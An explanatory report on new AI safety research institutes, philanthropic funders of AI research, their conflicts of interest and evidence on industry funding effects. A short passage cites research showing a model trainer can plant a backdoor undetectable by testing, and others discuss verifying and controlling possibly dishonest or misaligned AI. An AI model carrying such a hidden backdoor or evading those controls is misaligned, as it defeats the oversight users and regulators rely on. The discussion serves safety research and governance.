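The proof works by turning any successful attack into the solution of an older problem. Someone who could tell encrypted 0s from encrypted 1s could also tell the squares from the numbers that only look like squares, without knowing the secret primes. Mathematicians have studied that problem for two centuries and have found no fast way to solve it. If it is hard, the scheme is secure, so cryptographers can concentrate on whether that one assumption is true instead of worrying about every conceivable attack.

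The guarantee is still conditional. A large quantum computer could factor the key and read the messages, and an attacker might steal the primes from a badly protected laptop. Patched ciphers are often broken without warning, but cryptographers have known since 1994 that quantum computers would break the assumption that factoring is hard, and they have had time to develop schemes that rest on different assumptions.

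### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

RESI's possible topics include verification and delegation, modular architectures, incentives and strategic behaviour, cryptographic mechanisms, and legal mechanisms. Delegation shows most clearly why the analogy with cryptography is attractive. A person gives a task to a much more capable AI system, which may be dishonest, and wants to check the result without redoing the work.

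This is already possible for some tasks. Suppose an AI system multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The standard method takes a billion multiplications, but a user can check the answer with about three million, using a random test devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s. A wrong answer passes one test at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 separate tests is less than one in a million. Even a superintelligence couldn't exceed that limit, because it couldn't predict the user's random choices.

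RESI also plans to study composition, or whether safe parts remain safe when combined. Often they do not. For example, encryption hides the content of a message but not its length, so if a website compresses a page before encrypting it, an attacker who can insert text into the page can sometimes work out a secret from how much the page shrinks. An AI agent that uses other companies' tools and takes orders from several people has many more places where combining safe parts could create a flaw.

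Proofs that something can't be done are also useful. Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues had already proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no practical amount of testing would reveal. A regulator therefore can't rule out sabotage by testing only the finished model, and would also have to check how the company trained it.

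There are good reasons to doubt that this approach will carry over to a whole AI system. "The multiplication is correct" has an exact meaning, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "the system doesn't manipulate its user". RESI's founders would reply, correctly, that secrecy also seemed vague until cryptographers defined it. But secrecy was easier to define because a message has a clear owner and boundary. Whether advice is manipulative depends on what the listener wants and would accept on reflection, and people disagree about that even when no AI is involved.

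Learned systems are also hard to prove things about. A cryptographer designs a scheme so that a proof will be possible, whereas training produces billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, 2019) gave one of the best-known guarantees for a large image classifier. It guaranteed the right answer on 49% of test images against any attack that changed the pixels only very slightly. That was real progress, but it left out half the images and didn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

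In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), written before RESI existed, Andrew Dickson raised a broader objection to earlier proposals for provably safe AI. A proof applies to a mathematical description, and Dickson argued that nobody can describe the physical world accurately enough to prove that an AI system won't cause serious harm. For example, a proof could show that a program sends only approved instructions to a laboratory, but it couldn't show that those instructions are biologically harmless.

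RESI's approach may also be too slow. Zero-knowledge proofs took roughly three decades to go from their first definition in the 1980s to widespread practical use, and many AI developers expect AGI much sooner than that. RESI answers the question of whether its approach is fast enough with "It has to be", which gives no reason for confidence. It argues more convincingly that partial results can improve current systems along the way, and that AI agents can help to find and check proofs. It plans to use frontier AI throughout its research, so it will depend on the companies' products even if it takes none of their money.

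RESI will probably do best with the parts around a model, such as an agent's permissions, how it proves that it did a task, and which other systems can overrule it. People design those parts, so they can make them easier to prove things about. A proof that the model itself has good intentions seems much further away. Stronger controls around an untrusted model would still be valuable, and companies have a commercial reason to adopt controls that make it easier to release a product safely.

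### How quickly will society change?

STABL's founders start from people and organisations. Their April 2025 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet. Both transformed society, but building the equipment, changing working habits and writing the rules took a long time. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a conversation with Mounk, Narayanan said he expected AI's large effects to take decades, not months or years.

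STABL uses medicine as an example. Some technologists predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic would point out that clinical trials take years even after a promising drug is found. STABL's founders agree about the delay, but they would also ask whether computer simulations could safely replace some of the tests, and what regulators would have to change before anyone could rely on the simulations.

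This leads STABL to four research directions. It wants to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and to work out how society can defend itself against the risks of advanced AI. It also wants to study what benefits and harms appear as people adopt the technology, how this adoption disrupts jobs and other parts of life, and how institutions should reform.

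STABL's founders think alignment can be only part of the defence, because people can undo it in models that anyone can download. They want more work on controlling and monitoring systems that may be misaligned, and on protecting likely targets such as power grids and hospitals. They also want society to recover faster when those defences fail, which they consider the most neglected task. Narayanan and Kapoor's *The newsletter at a glance* lists a March 2024 essay that compared building a model nobody can misuse to building a computer nobody can use for bad things.

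The Anthropic Institute covers much of the same ground but expects change to come sooner. At its launch, Anthropic predicted that the next two years would bring far more dramatic progress than the previous five. Its published questions fall into four areas:

- **Economic diffusion** covers who adopts AI, what it does to jobs and who receives the gains. One question is what happens to an industry if three people can do work that once took 300. Another is how anyone becomes an expert if AI takes over the junior jobs in which people used to learn.
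- **Threats and resilience** covers AI that helps attackers, particularly with computers and biology. The Institute asks whether AI favours attack over defence, how insurers and markets could put a price on the new risks, and whether governments and companies need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.
- **AI systems in the wild** covers how people and AI affect each other. The Institute wants to know what happens to a society's beliefs when much of the population consults the same few models, and whether people lose the habit of thinking critically. It also asks which existing laws could apply to AI agents, for instance whether the law on abandoned ships could help with agents that nobody supervises.
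- **AI-driven R&D** covers AI systems that do scientific research, including research on AI itself.

Anthropic might not like the answers to several of these questions. A study of whether relying on AI weakens critical thinking could find that Anthropic's own product does so. The agenda also includes ways of sharing the economic gains from AI, some of which could mean higher taxes on companies like Anthropic. The list is therefore fairly good evidence that the company didn't restrict its researchers to flattering subjects, though publishing an unflattering answer is harder than asking the question.

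The Institute's greatest advantage is Anthropic's data on how people use its models. The Institute has promised more detailed and more frequent releases of the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks AI use and its effects on work. Outsiders can't collect this information themselves or easily check what Anthropic leaves out. The Institute also asks how people outside the frontier developers could study real-world use of AI. Anthropic could partly answer that question by giving independent researchers access to its records, with users' identities removed.

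Outside researchers can take part. The Anthropic Fellows programme pays people to spend four months on the Institute's questions with a mentor from its staff, though a fellow normally works on a question the company has already chosen. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an Anthropic researcher, also wrote a review of the evidence on retraining workers, which Anthropic published.

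Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, describes one of the Institute's concerns as giving everyone a stake in the growth that AI produces. Two of the Institute's first essays deal with society. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluate eleven policies governments could use to manage economic disruption from AI. Stephen Cave starts by asking what kind of society people want. Given the disasters that utopian movements caused in the twentieth century, he recommends a pragmatic utopianism based on humility and hope.

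STABL and the company institutes could make different recommendations even if they agreed on every fact about today's AI. If millions of jobs will disappear within two years, governments need emergency income support. If the change takes thirty years, schools, pensions and professional training matter more. Readers could tell which forecast was failing if each institute said what it expects to see by a particular date.

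### Measuring recursive self-improvement

STABL and the Anthropic Institute both want to know how close AI is to recursive self-improvement. If each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly, progress could become too fast for governments to follow. The bottlenecks that STABL's founders describe would still slow the use of AI in hospitals or courts, but they might slow research done on a company's own computers less. Recursive self-improvement is therefore a serious test of the founders' worldview, and they deserve credit for putting it first on their agenda.

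Their main complaint is that existing tests concentrate on tasks a computer can mark, such as whether a program runs. AI has improved very quickly at these tasks, partly because developers can train it on anything a computer can mark. But much of research depends on judgments that a computer can't mark, such as choosing a worthwhile question, noticing that an odd result matters and deciding when the evidence is good enough.

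Suppose researchers spend half their time on work that a computer can check and half on work that needs judgement. If AI makes the checkable work 100 times faster and doesn't help with the rest, a project that took 100 days now takes 50.5, so research goes about twice as fast. Making the checkable work instant would only shorten the project to 50 days. An explosion in AI progress would require AI to get much better at the judgement as well.

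STABL plans to test this through CRUX, a project that Narayanan, Kapoor and many co-authors introduced in April 2026 to evaluate AI on long, messy tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an early CRUX test that gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

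Using unpublished papers was sensible because the agents couldn't find the answers online. But two cases are very few, and the original authors may have been hard to please when someone else approached their question differently. Developers have since released stronger models. STABL plans to repeat the evaluations regularly with better models and surrounding software, and readers will learn much more from the trend than from the first result.

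STABL also wants researchers to compare rival explanations of AI progress instead of forecasting from only one. One explanation is that higher scores on checkable tasks lead directly to better real-world performance. If so, each new model that scores higher on coding tests should also write papers that experts are more willing to accept. If coding scores rise but experts keep rejecting the papers, the explanation is probably wrong.

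A related question is whether an AI's skills carry over from fields with plenty of good data to fields with little. AI might rapidly improve itself at mathematics but stay mediocre at running a business, because nobody has recorded millions of business decisions with their outcomes. STABL suggests measuring these skills separately, since a single score could hide the difference.

STABL's founders say people who worry about superintelligence dominate this research and tend to share assumptions. That's a fair criticism, but a group that expects bottlenecks may also design tests that find them. STABL could address that risk by announcing in advance which results would change its mind and asking researchers with the opposite view to help choose the tasks and judges.

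The Anthropic Institute can study the problem from inside a company. It asks how to measure the overall speed of AI research and which measurements would give early warning, and it has promised more detail on how AI tools have sped up Anthropic's own work. That detail would be direct evidence about a frontier developer, which STABL can't get by testing released models. But Anthropic's reputation and sales depend partly on people believing its models are extremely capable. The two kinds of evidence would be most convincing together, for example if Anthropic reported a sharp acceleration and outside experts also began to accept papers written by AI.

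### Slowing down, or not building it

Hassabis's essay for the DeepMind Institute comes closest to a plan for restraint. According to Cadena 3, he wants the United States to lead a standards body for frontier AI. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, passing them could become a condition for deploying a frontier model in the United States. The body would consult companies on its early tests but later write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

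He adds that the arrangement could become stricter if the situation were serious enough, and could include a coordinated slowdown among frontier developers. A public body might also make such a slowdown legally safer than a private agreement between competitors. But Hassabis leads a company that the body would regulate, and 30 days is a short time to find a subtle danger. Testing just before release also does nothing about a model that is dangerous while its developer is using it internally.

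The Anthropic Institute asks where anyone could intervene to slow an "intelligence explosion", and whether governments or companies should have that power. It wants to design a fire drill in which company leaders, boards and governments would practise making that decision. It also asks whether AI companies and governments could control how fast AI spreads through each part of the economy, much as central banks use interest rates to restrain inflation. It's unusual for a company to ask how someone might slow the spread of its own product.

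STABL's founders accept that slowing down can give people time to shape a technology's effects, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. RESI's founders want the safety theory ready while companies are still building more powerful systems. Both groups expect AI to keep advancing and ask how to respond.

None of the four institutes studies whether anyone should build advanced AI. A company institute has an obvious reason to avoid the question, since a "no" would mean the end of the company's main business. But RESI and STABL, neither of which has established industry funding, don't study it either. Founders who believe advanced AI is coming anyway will see little point in the question, whoever funds them, so its absence is only weak evidence that funders suppressed it.

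Whether governments should allow advanced AI is still a significant gap in the research. Researchers could compare the expected benefits of AGI with the risk of disaster, study whether less general systems could provide most of the benefits, and examine whether countries could enforce a ban. They might find that a ban is impossible or would do more harm than good. Without that work, governments will get much better advice on how to manage advanced AI than on whether to allow it.

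A dash in the table means the question is neither in the institute's stated agenda nor the main subject of any of its first essays.

| Question | Anthropic Institute | DeepMind Institute | RESI | STABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can people keep capable AI systems under control? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How should laws or institutions adapt? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a possible working group | Yes |
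| How will AI affect jobs and the economy? | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| How can society withstand attacks that use AI? | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| How close is recursive self-improvement? | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| What happens to beliefs when many people consult the same few models? | Yes | – | – | – |
| How can developers keep a model's reasoning readable? | – | Yes | – | – |
| Which safety properties can designers guarantee before deployment? | – | – | Yes | – |
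| Which causal model of AI progress fits the evidence best? | – | – | – | Yes |
| How could anyone slow AI progress in an emergency? | Yes | Yes, within a proposal for a standards body | – | – |
| Should anyone build advanced AI at all? | No; asks how to govern and slow it | No; expects AGI soon | No; prepares for superintelligence | No; expects rapid progress to continue |

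## What do founders and investors fund from their own fortunes?

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. He also funds the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Through MIRI, he helps pay for work on whether anyone should build advanced AI, a question the four new institutes do not address.

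When founders or investors sell AI shares and donate the proceeds, the gift doesn't appear in the company's budget, and the company can truthfully say that it gave nothing. To judge such a gift, it helps to ask separately what the donor gains if AI companies prosper and who picks the projects.

### Schmidt Sciences and AI2050

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and his wife Wendy created Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to bring together much of their science funding. Its AI2050 programme, which makes awards to individual researchers known as fellows, started in 2022 at another of their organisations with a pledge of $125 million over five years. Schmidt Sciences announced $18 million in awards in November 2025.

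The programme asks researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, then to work out which problems people must have solved along the way. Its agenda is a working list of hard problems, which includes making AI systems reliable, keeping control of AGI, sharing the economic gains, managing rivalry between countries and using AI against disease and other global problems. Kelly Chibale, one of the fellows, is tailoring drug discovery to the genetic diversity of African populations. Another fellow, Gege Wen, uses AI to study large-scale energy storage.

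AI2050's list is broad enough to include research that no company would pay for. But its opening question assumes that people built advanced AI and that it went well, so a researcher who thinks the best outcome requires not building AGI would have to dispute that premise. AI2050 also finds its fellows largely through nominations, which makes it harder for an outsider with an unpopular idea to be selected.

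Schmidt conceived AI2050 with James Manyika, who joined Google as a senior executive in 2022 and now helps lead the DeepMind Institute. Google's accounts show no payment to AI2050, but much of the money came from the fortune Schmidt made at Google, and a Google executive helped shape AI2050's research questions.

### The Laude Institute

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist, co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity. In June 2025 he put $100 million of his own money into the Laude Institute, a non-profit that funds computer science research. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) connects the project to a decline in publishing by technology companies, which have hired many of the best academics and now keep more of their work secret.

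SiliconANGLE's *Andy Konwinski, co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity AI, launches $100M research institute* (2025) describes two grant programmes. Slingshots gives small, fast grants to early projects. One grant paid for a test of AI agents that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited when he launched Claude 4. Moonshots began with plans for $2 million in seed grants, with two grants of $250,000 in each of four areas: healthcare, retraining workers, scientific discovery and civic discourse. Larger grants were to follow.

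A much bigger sum, $3 million a year for five years, is going to a new AI systems laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Its leaders include Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, who co-founded Databricks with Konwinski. Konwinski has thus committed 15% of his original $100 million to a laboratory that his business partners help to run. Both are distinguished computer scientists, and a donor naturally knows the people in his field, but it would be useful to know who else reviewed the grant.

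Laude's board includes Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who used to lead AI research at Meta. Konwinski also founded Laude Ventures, an investment fund for young companies that SiliconANGLE calls a kind of sister organisation. If a grant leads to a promising start-up, the fund may hear about it before other investors do. This could help good research reach users, which is the institute's stated purpose. It also gives Konwinski a possible financial reason to prefer research that can be sold. The institute could ease that concern by publishing which grantees the fund later invests in.

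### Coefficient Giving

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are much larger donors. Their foundation, Good Ventures, held about $10 billion in November 2025. Their grant adviser, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, farm animal welfare and AI safety.

Staff at Coefficient Giving find and investigate most of the grants, but the couple chose the overall approach of looking for problems that are large, neglected and solvable. Tuna's case for funding AI safety is that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no comparable incentives to make it safe.

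In July 2026, Coefficient made its largest grant for technical AI safety, worth up to $160 million, to Resolution, a new non-profit formerly called Sequent. That is more than four times the total that the Alignment Project shared among 60 projects. Resolution wants AI systems to do much of the work of alignment research. For example, a human theorist might ask when a weak AI system can reliably check the work of a stronger one. The theorist could then have a model propose hundreds of possible proofs, discard those with errors and test the remaining ideas on real models.

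Resolution argues that today's best models can make real progress on theory, and that theorists can check their results more reliably than researchers trying to raise a test score. An AI system can generate a false proof, but a person or a program can often find the error. A correct proof based on an unrealistic assumption is more dangerous, because a proof checker would accept it. This is presumably why Resolution also plans experiments, though it has ruled out large training runs.

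The grant gives Resolution $108 million as a base and up to $52 million more, depending on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers.

These conditions limit how much Coefficient can lose. Suppose Resolution plans to hire 60 researchers but can find only 30 good ones. If it already had the full $160 million, it might lower its standards or leave money unspent. Under the conditions, Coefficient can keep up to a third of the money and spend it elsewhere. The computing condition protects Coefficient in a similar way, since nobody can predict how much AI models will cost to run in two years or how many experiments will be worthwhile.

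Coefficient also gets information and some leverage. To show that it needs more computing power, Resolution will probably have to explain which experiments it wants to run, which gives Coefficient another chance to judge the research plan. If the two define success in hiring by headcount alone, Resolution would be rewarded for growing quickly, even if the extra people weren't very good. Resolution's grant announcement didn't give a target or say who would decide whether it had met one.

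Neither condition depends on what Resolution finds. One of its stated aims is to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard, and under the announced terms it could report such obstacles without losing the $52 million. This makes the grant safer for an honest researcher than one that paid only for successful results.

But Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution expects to need more money later and hopes to raise it from several sources once it has shown some success. Until then, its staff have a strong reason to keep Coefficient happy, regardless of the contract's terms.

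The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. A coalition of governments and companies could hardly move that fast, and speed is valuable if Resolution is right that superintelligence may arrive within a few years. But six weeks leaves outside experts little time to criticise a plan of this size. Some of the money will probably also go back to AI companies, because Resolution intends to spend part of it on tokens, the units of text by which these companies charge for using their models.

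### How Jaan Tallinn divides his grants

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a changing group of outside evaluators, called recommenders, to advise him. The fund recommended $19 million in grants in 2024 and $34.3 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI. It planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, with new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

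Applicants first need a small advance, called a speculation grant, from someone Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers trusts. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each recommender then reads the applications and enters a curve for each organisation, showing how valuable the next dollar would be given how much the organisation has already received. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.

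A simplified example shows how software can turn these curves into grants. Suppose a recommender called Ana thinks the first dollar for organisation X is worth 10 points and the first dollar for organisation Y is worth 5. In both cases, the value of a further dollar falls steadily and reaches zero at $1 million. If x and y are the amounts already given, in millions of dollars, the next dollar is worth

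$$u_X = 10(1-x), \qquad u_Y = 5(1-y).$$

Tallinn's curves give Ana $800,000 to direct. The first $500,000 goes to X, because up to that point another dollar for X is worth more than 5 points. The software then divides the remaining $300,000 so that the next dollar is worth the same at X as at Y. X ends up with $600,000 and Y with $200,000, when another dollar would be worth 4 points at either one.

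Another recommender, Ben, sees no value in X or Y and wants to fund only organisation Z. Under Tallinn's curves, Ben has $400,000 to allocate, so Z gets all of it even though Ana would have given it nothing. Ana might have blocked the grant in an ordinary committee.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund deliberately uses a system that generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). This helps unusual research, which committees often reject because nobody objects to the safer choice. It also means that a grant doesn't show that the recommenders as a group approved of the project.

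Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, with six on the main track, three on a track about protecting freedom from concentrated power and three on a track about fairness. The software also created an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's curves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that the organisers had expected the freedom and fairness tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each, but the freedom recommenders ended up with $14 million and the fairness recommenders with $1.8 million.

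Tallinn's confidence in particular recommenders probably explains much of that gap, since his curves determine how much money each one can direct. He has delegated much of the work of choosing, and some discretion, but he selects the recommenders, can adjust the results and has the final say.

MIRI's grant is a useful test of how the fund handles conflicts of interest. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, were both main-track recommenders in 2025. The fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI that year, but only $46,000 came from the main track. Nearly all the rest came from the freedom track, where neither served. This suggests that they didn't direct money to their own organisation, but they could still have had informal influence, because the fund lets recommenders talk freely to one another and to Tallinn outside the formal process.

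Tallinn also funds critics of Anthropic, despite his investment in the company. Besides MIRI, the 2025 round included $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which scrutinises what AI companies do about safety, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers. His beliefs seem to influence the agenda much more than his shares do. He has worried for years that AI could cause human extinction, and organisations that share this concern do well in his rounds, while the fairness recommenders directed only about 5% of the money.

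The fund tries to make its grantees less dependent on Tallinn. About $9.7 million of the 2025 money was in matching pledges, which he pays only if other people give too. MIRI accepted $1,392,000 on these terms. If the match is one-to-one, MIRI has to raise another $1,392,000 elsewhere to collect it all. The software gives a boost to applicants who accept such pledges, which encourages them to look for other donors.

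### Sam Altman and the cash-transfer trial

In 2015, Sam Altman pledged $10 million to start the laboratory that became OpenResearch, which has already produced results. He was interested in universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, as a possible answer to a future in which AI does much of the work.

Altman gave $14 million towards a $60 million OpenResearch study of cash payments and helped to raise the rest, according to the Observer. OpenResearch recruited about 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. It gave a random third of them $1,000 a month for three years and, for comparison, gave the others $50 a month. The payments alone would have cost about $40 million.

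Eva Vivalt and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that people who received $1,000 a month worked one or two hours a week less than the comparison group and were slightly less likely to have a job. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no sign that the money helped people move into better jobs, as supporters of basic income had hoped it would.

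*Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), by Sarah Miller and colleagues, also reported mixed results. Recipients felt less stressed and had more secure access to food, but these gains faded after the first year. Surveys and blood tests showed no improvement in physical health over the three years, although recipients used more medical care.

The money did help in other ways. Recipients spent much of it on essentials and had more freedom in decisions about work and housing, but it didn't solve problems such as chronic illness or a shortage of affordable homes. An advocate of basic income would probably have hoped for a clearer success, so the study is good evidence that a backer can pay for a fair test of a favourite idea. Random assignment helped make the test fair, because neither Altman nor the researchers could pick the people most likely to do well with the money.

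The trial can't show whether basic income would work after AI had replaced millions of workers. Most recipients could still look for ordinary jobs. Their neighbours weren't getting the same payments, so the researchers couldn't observe how wages or rents would change if everyone received them.

Altman has since become less enthusiastic about basic income. In an April 2026 interview, he said fixed cash payments might not be enough as AI changes the labour market. He has also floated "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or donate. OpenResearch didn't test that idea. It deserves at least as much scrutiny as basic income, because it would give people a product that Altman's company makes.

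### Which donors own shares in AI companies?

Moskovitz and Schmidt joined Tallinn in Anthropic's first investment round, so three of these donors helped to start a company whose safety is one of the main subjects of the research they fund. Similarly, Reid Hoffman was one of OpenAI's founding donors, and his charitable foundation was among the first investors in its capped-profit company in 2019.

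| Donor | Programme | Main source of wealth | Stake in a frontier developer | Who chooses projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric and Wendy Schmidt | AI2050 | Google | Google shares; early Anthropic investment, current size unclear | Schmidt Sciences, largely from nominations |
| Andy Konwinski | Laude Institute | Databricks and Perplexity | None established | Not established |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Coefficient Giving | Facebook | Early Anthropic stake, now held by an unnamed non-profit | Coefficient Giving's staff advise; Good Ventures pays |
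| Jaan Tallinn | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Skype and technology investments | Early Anthropic investment, current size unclear | Recommenders; Tallinn has the final say |
| Sam Altman | OpenResearch | Start-up investments | Runs OpenAI, but little of his fortune is OpenAI equity | OpenResearch |

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from them, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*. This reduces their conflicts of interest but doesn't remove them all, because the non-profit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. The couple haven't disclosed which non-profit holds the shares, so outsiders can't tell who controls them or what the shares will fund.

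Personal ties can matter as much as shares. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with the couple, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later took a job at the company. A grantee who wants to criticise Anthropic may reasonably wonder how Coefficient will react, though none of this shows that Coefficient favours the company.

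### What the Anthropic listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth from the company, which came to $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's fortune, which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion.

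Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, worth another $75 billion at the offer price. Employees can give shares to charity too, and the company matches their gifts with more shares.

Charities can't spend most of this yet. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the founders' promises are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them. The Swedish report also cites TechCrunch's estimate that all the commitments by Anthropic and its staff total $156 billion. The founders' pledge and the new fund alone would exceed that at the offer price, so these totals are best treated as rough guesses about future wealth.

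These sums also change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which briefly made the founders' pledge worth about $150 billion. Five days later the shares fell below $83, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. The drop cut the pledge's value by around $38 billion, nearly four times everything Good Ventures held a year earlier.

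Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth over $280 million the day after Anthropic's trading debut. The company also let some current and former employees sell about 300 million shares immediately, and roughly 300 million more were due to become tradable on 15 December, according to Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut*. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so any large increase in grants will probably come after that.

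Nobody knows how much will go to research on advanced AI. Many Anthropic employees have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. It supports AI safety, but also global health and animal welfare. GiveWell funds cost-effective charities, mostly in global health. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected the listing to bring much more money from other donors.

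### What recipients say about depending on these donors

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a funder of research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They learned this after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 and his charitable fund could no longer pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and the sale of that stake raised $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

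Shares in a real and profitable business are safer than promises from a fraudulent exchange. But if Anthropic's founders and staff become the main donors to AI safety, a fall in the company's share price could hurt dozens of research groups at once, even those with many donors, because those donors' wealth may depend on the same shares.

Good Ventures gave $700,000 to support the public work on AI safety of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, at the University of Toronto. In the university's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), Hinton says philanthropy is very important for AI safety at the moment, but that it's a problem that philanthropists pay for most of it. He estimates that 1% of corporate investment goes to safety. He objects that companies pay too little, and doesn't accuse his donors of interfering.

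Grantees rarely criticise a current funder in public, so their silence about interference is weak evidence that none occurs. Some grantees are already getting to know the next group of donors. Shorb said he had met a couple of Anthropic employees and was trying to be "gentle and slow and respectful", because so many people would soon be asking them for money. That is sensible for a charity that studies wild animals, but it would be much more awkward for an organisation that tests whether Anthropic's models are dangerous.

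## Does industry funding change what researchers study and find?

Grantees rarely criticise a donor in public, so a better way to look for the donor's influence is to compare their publications with those of other researchers. A funding effect is a systematic difference between the questions or conclusions of industry-funded research and those of other research. There is strong evidence of a funding effect in medicine. In AI, there is reasonable evidence that companies' own researchers neglect some questions, but nobody has yet shown that company money changes what outside researchers find.

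### Questions, results and conclusions

Suppose an AI company pays a university team to study whether chatbots make people lonely. The money could change the question, so that the team instead studies whether chatbots comfort people who are already lonely. It could change the result, for instance if the team follows users for only two weeks and misses harm that takes a year to appear. It could also change the conclusion if the team finds a small rise in loneliness but writes that chatbots are safe for most people.

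Industry funding could affect researchers' questions, results or conclusions, and each effect requires different evidence. To detect an effect on questions, we can compare the topics of research with and without industry funding, ideally including proposals that funders rejected. An effect on results is harder to detect because it requires comparing many studies of the same question with different funders, including unpublished studies. To detect an effect on conclusions, we have to check whether a paper's summary fits its own data.

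Even a clear difference between industry-funded and other research doesn't prove that a funder pressured anyone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone.

Industry funding can change what a field finds without changing any researcher's methods or opinions. Suppose 100 equally honest researchers each publish one study of whether a product harms its users. Half run short trials, which find harm 20% of the time, and half run long trials, which find it 60% of the time. A company then funds a second study by 40 of the short-trial researchers. The 80 studies by these researchers find harm 20% of the time, compared with 53% for the other 60 studies. The share of all studies that find harm falls from 40% to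 34%.

If asked about pressure from the company, these researchers would truthfully report none. Policymakers who counted the studies would still underestimate the harm.

### What medicine has found

The best evidence on results and conclusions is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. It combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than independent ones to find that the treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. For example, if half of the independent studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of the sponsored ones would report favourable results and 67% would reach favourable conclusions.

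Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies. This is evidence that sponsorship affects conclusions regardless of who chose the drug to test.

The evidence on side effects is weaker. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an earlier version of the review, which analysed 48 papers and found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms. By 2017 the estimate was too uncertain to support that claim.

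Sponsored trials were about as well run as independent ones on most standard checks, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting the treatment, so careless research doesn't explain the difference. Sponsors can get favourable results from a well-run trial by choosing an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can correctly show that a drug works without showing whether a competitor's drug works better.

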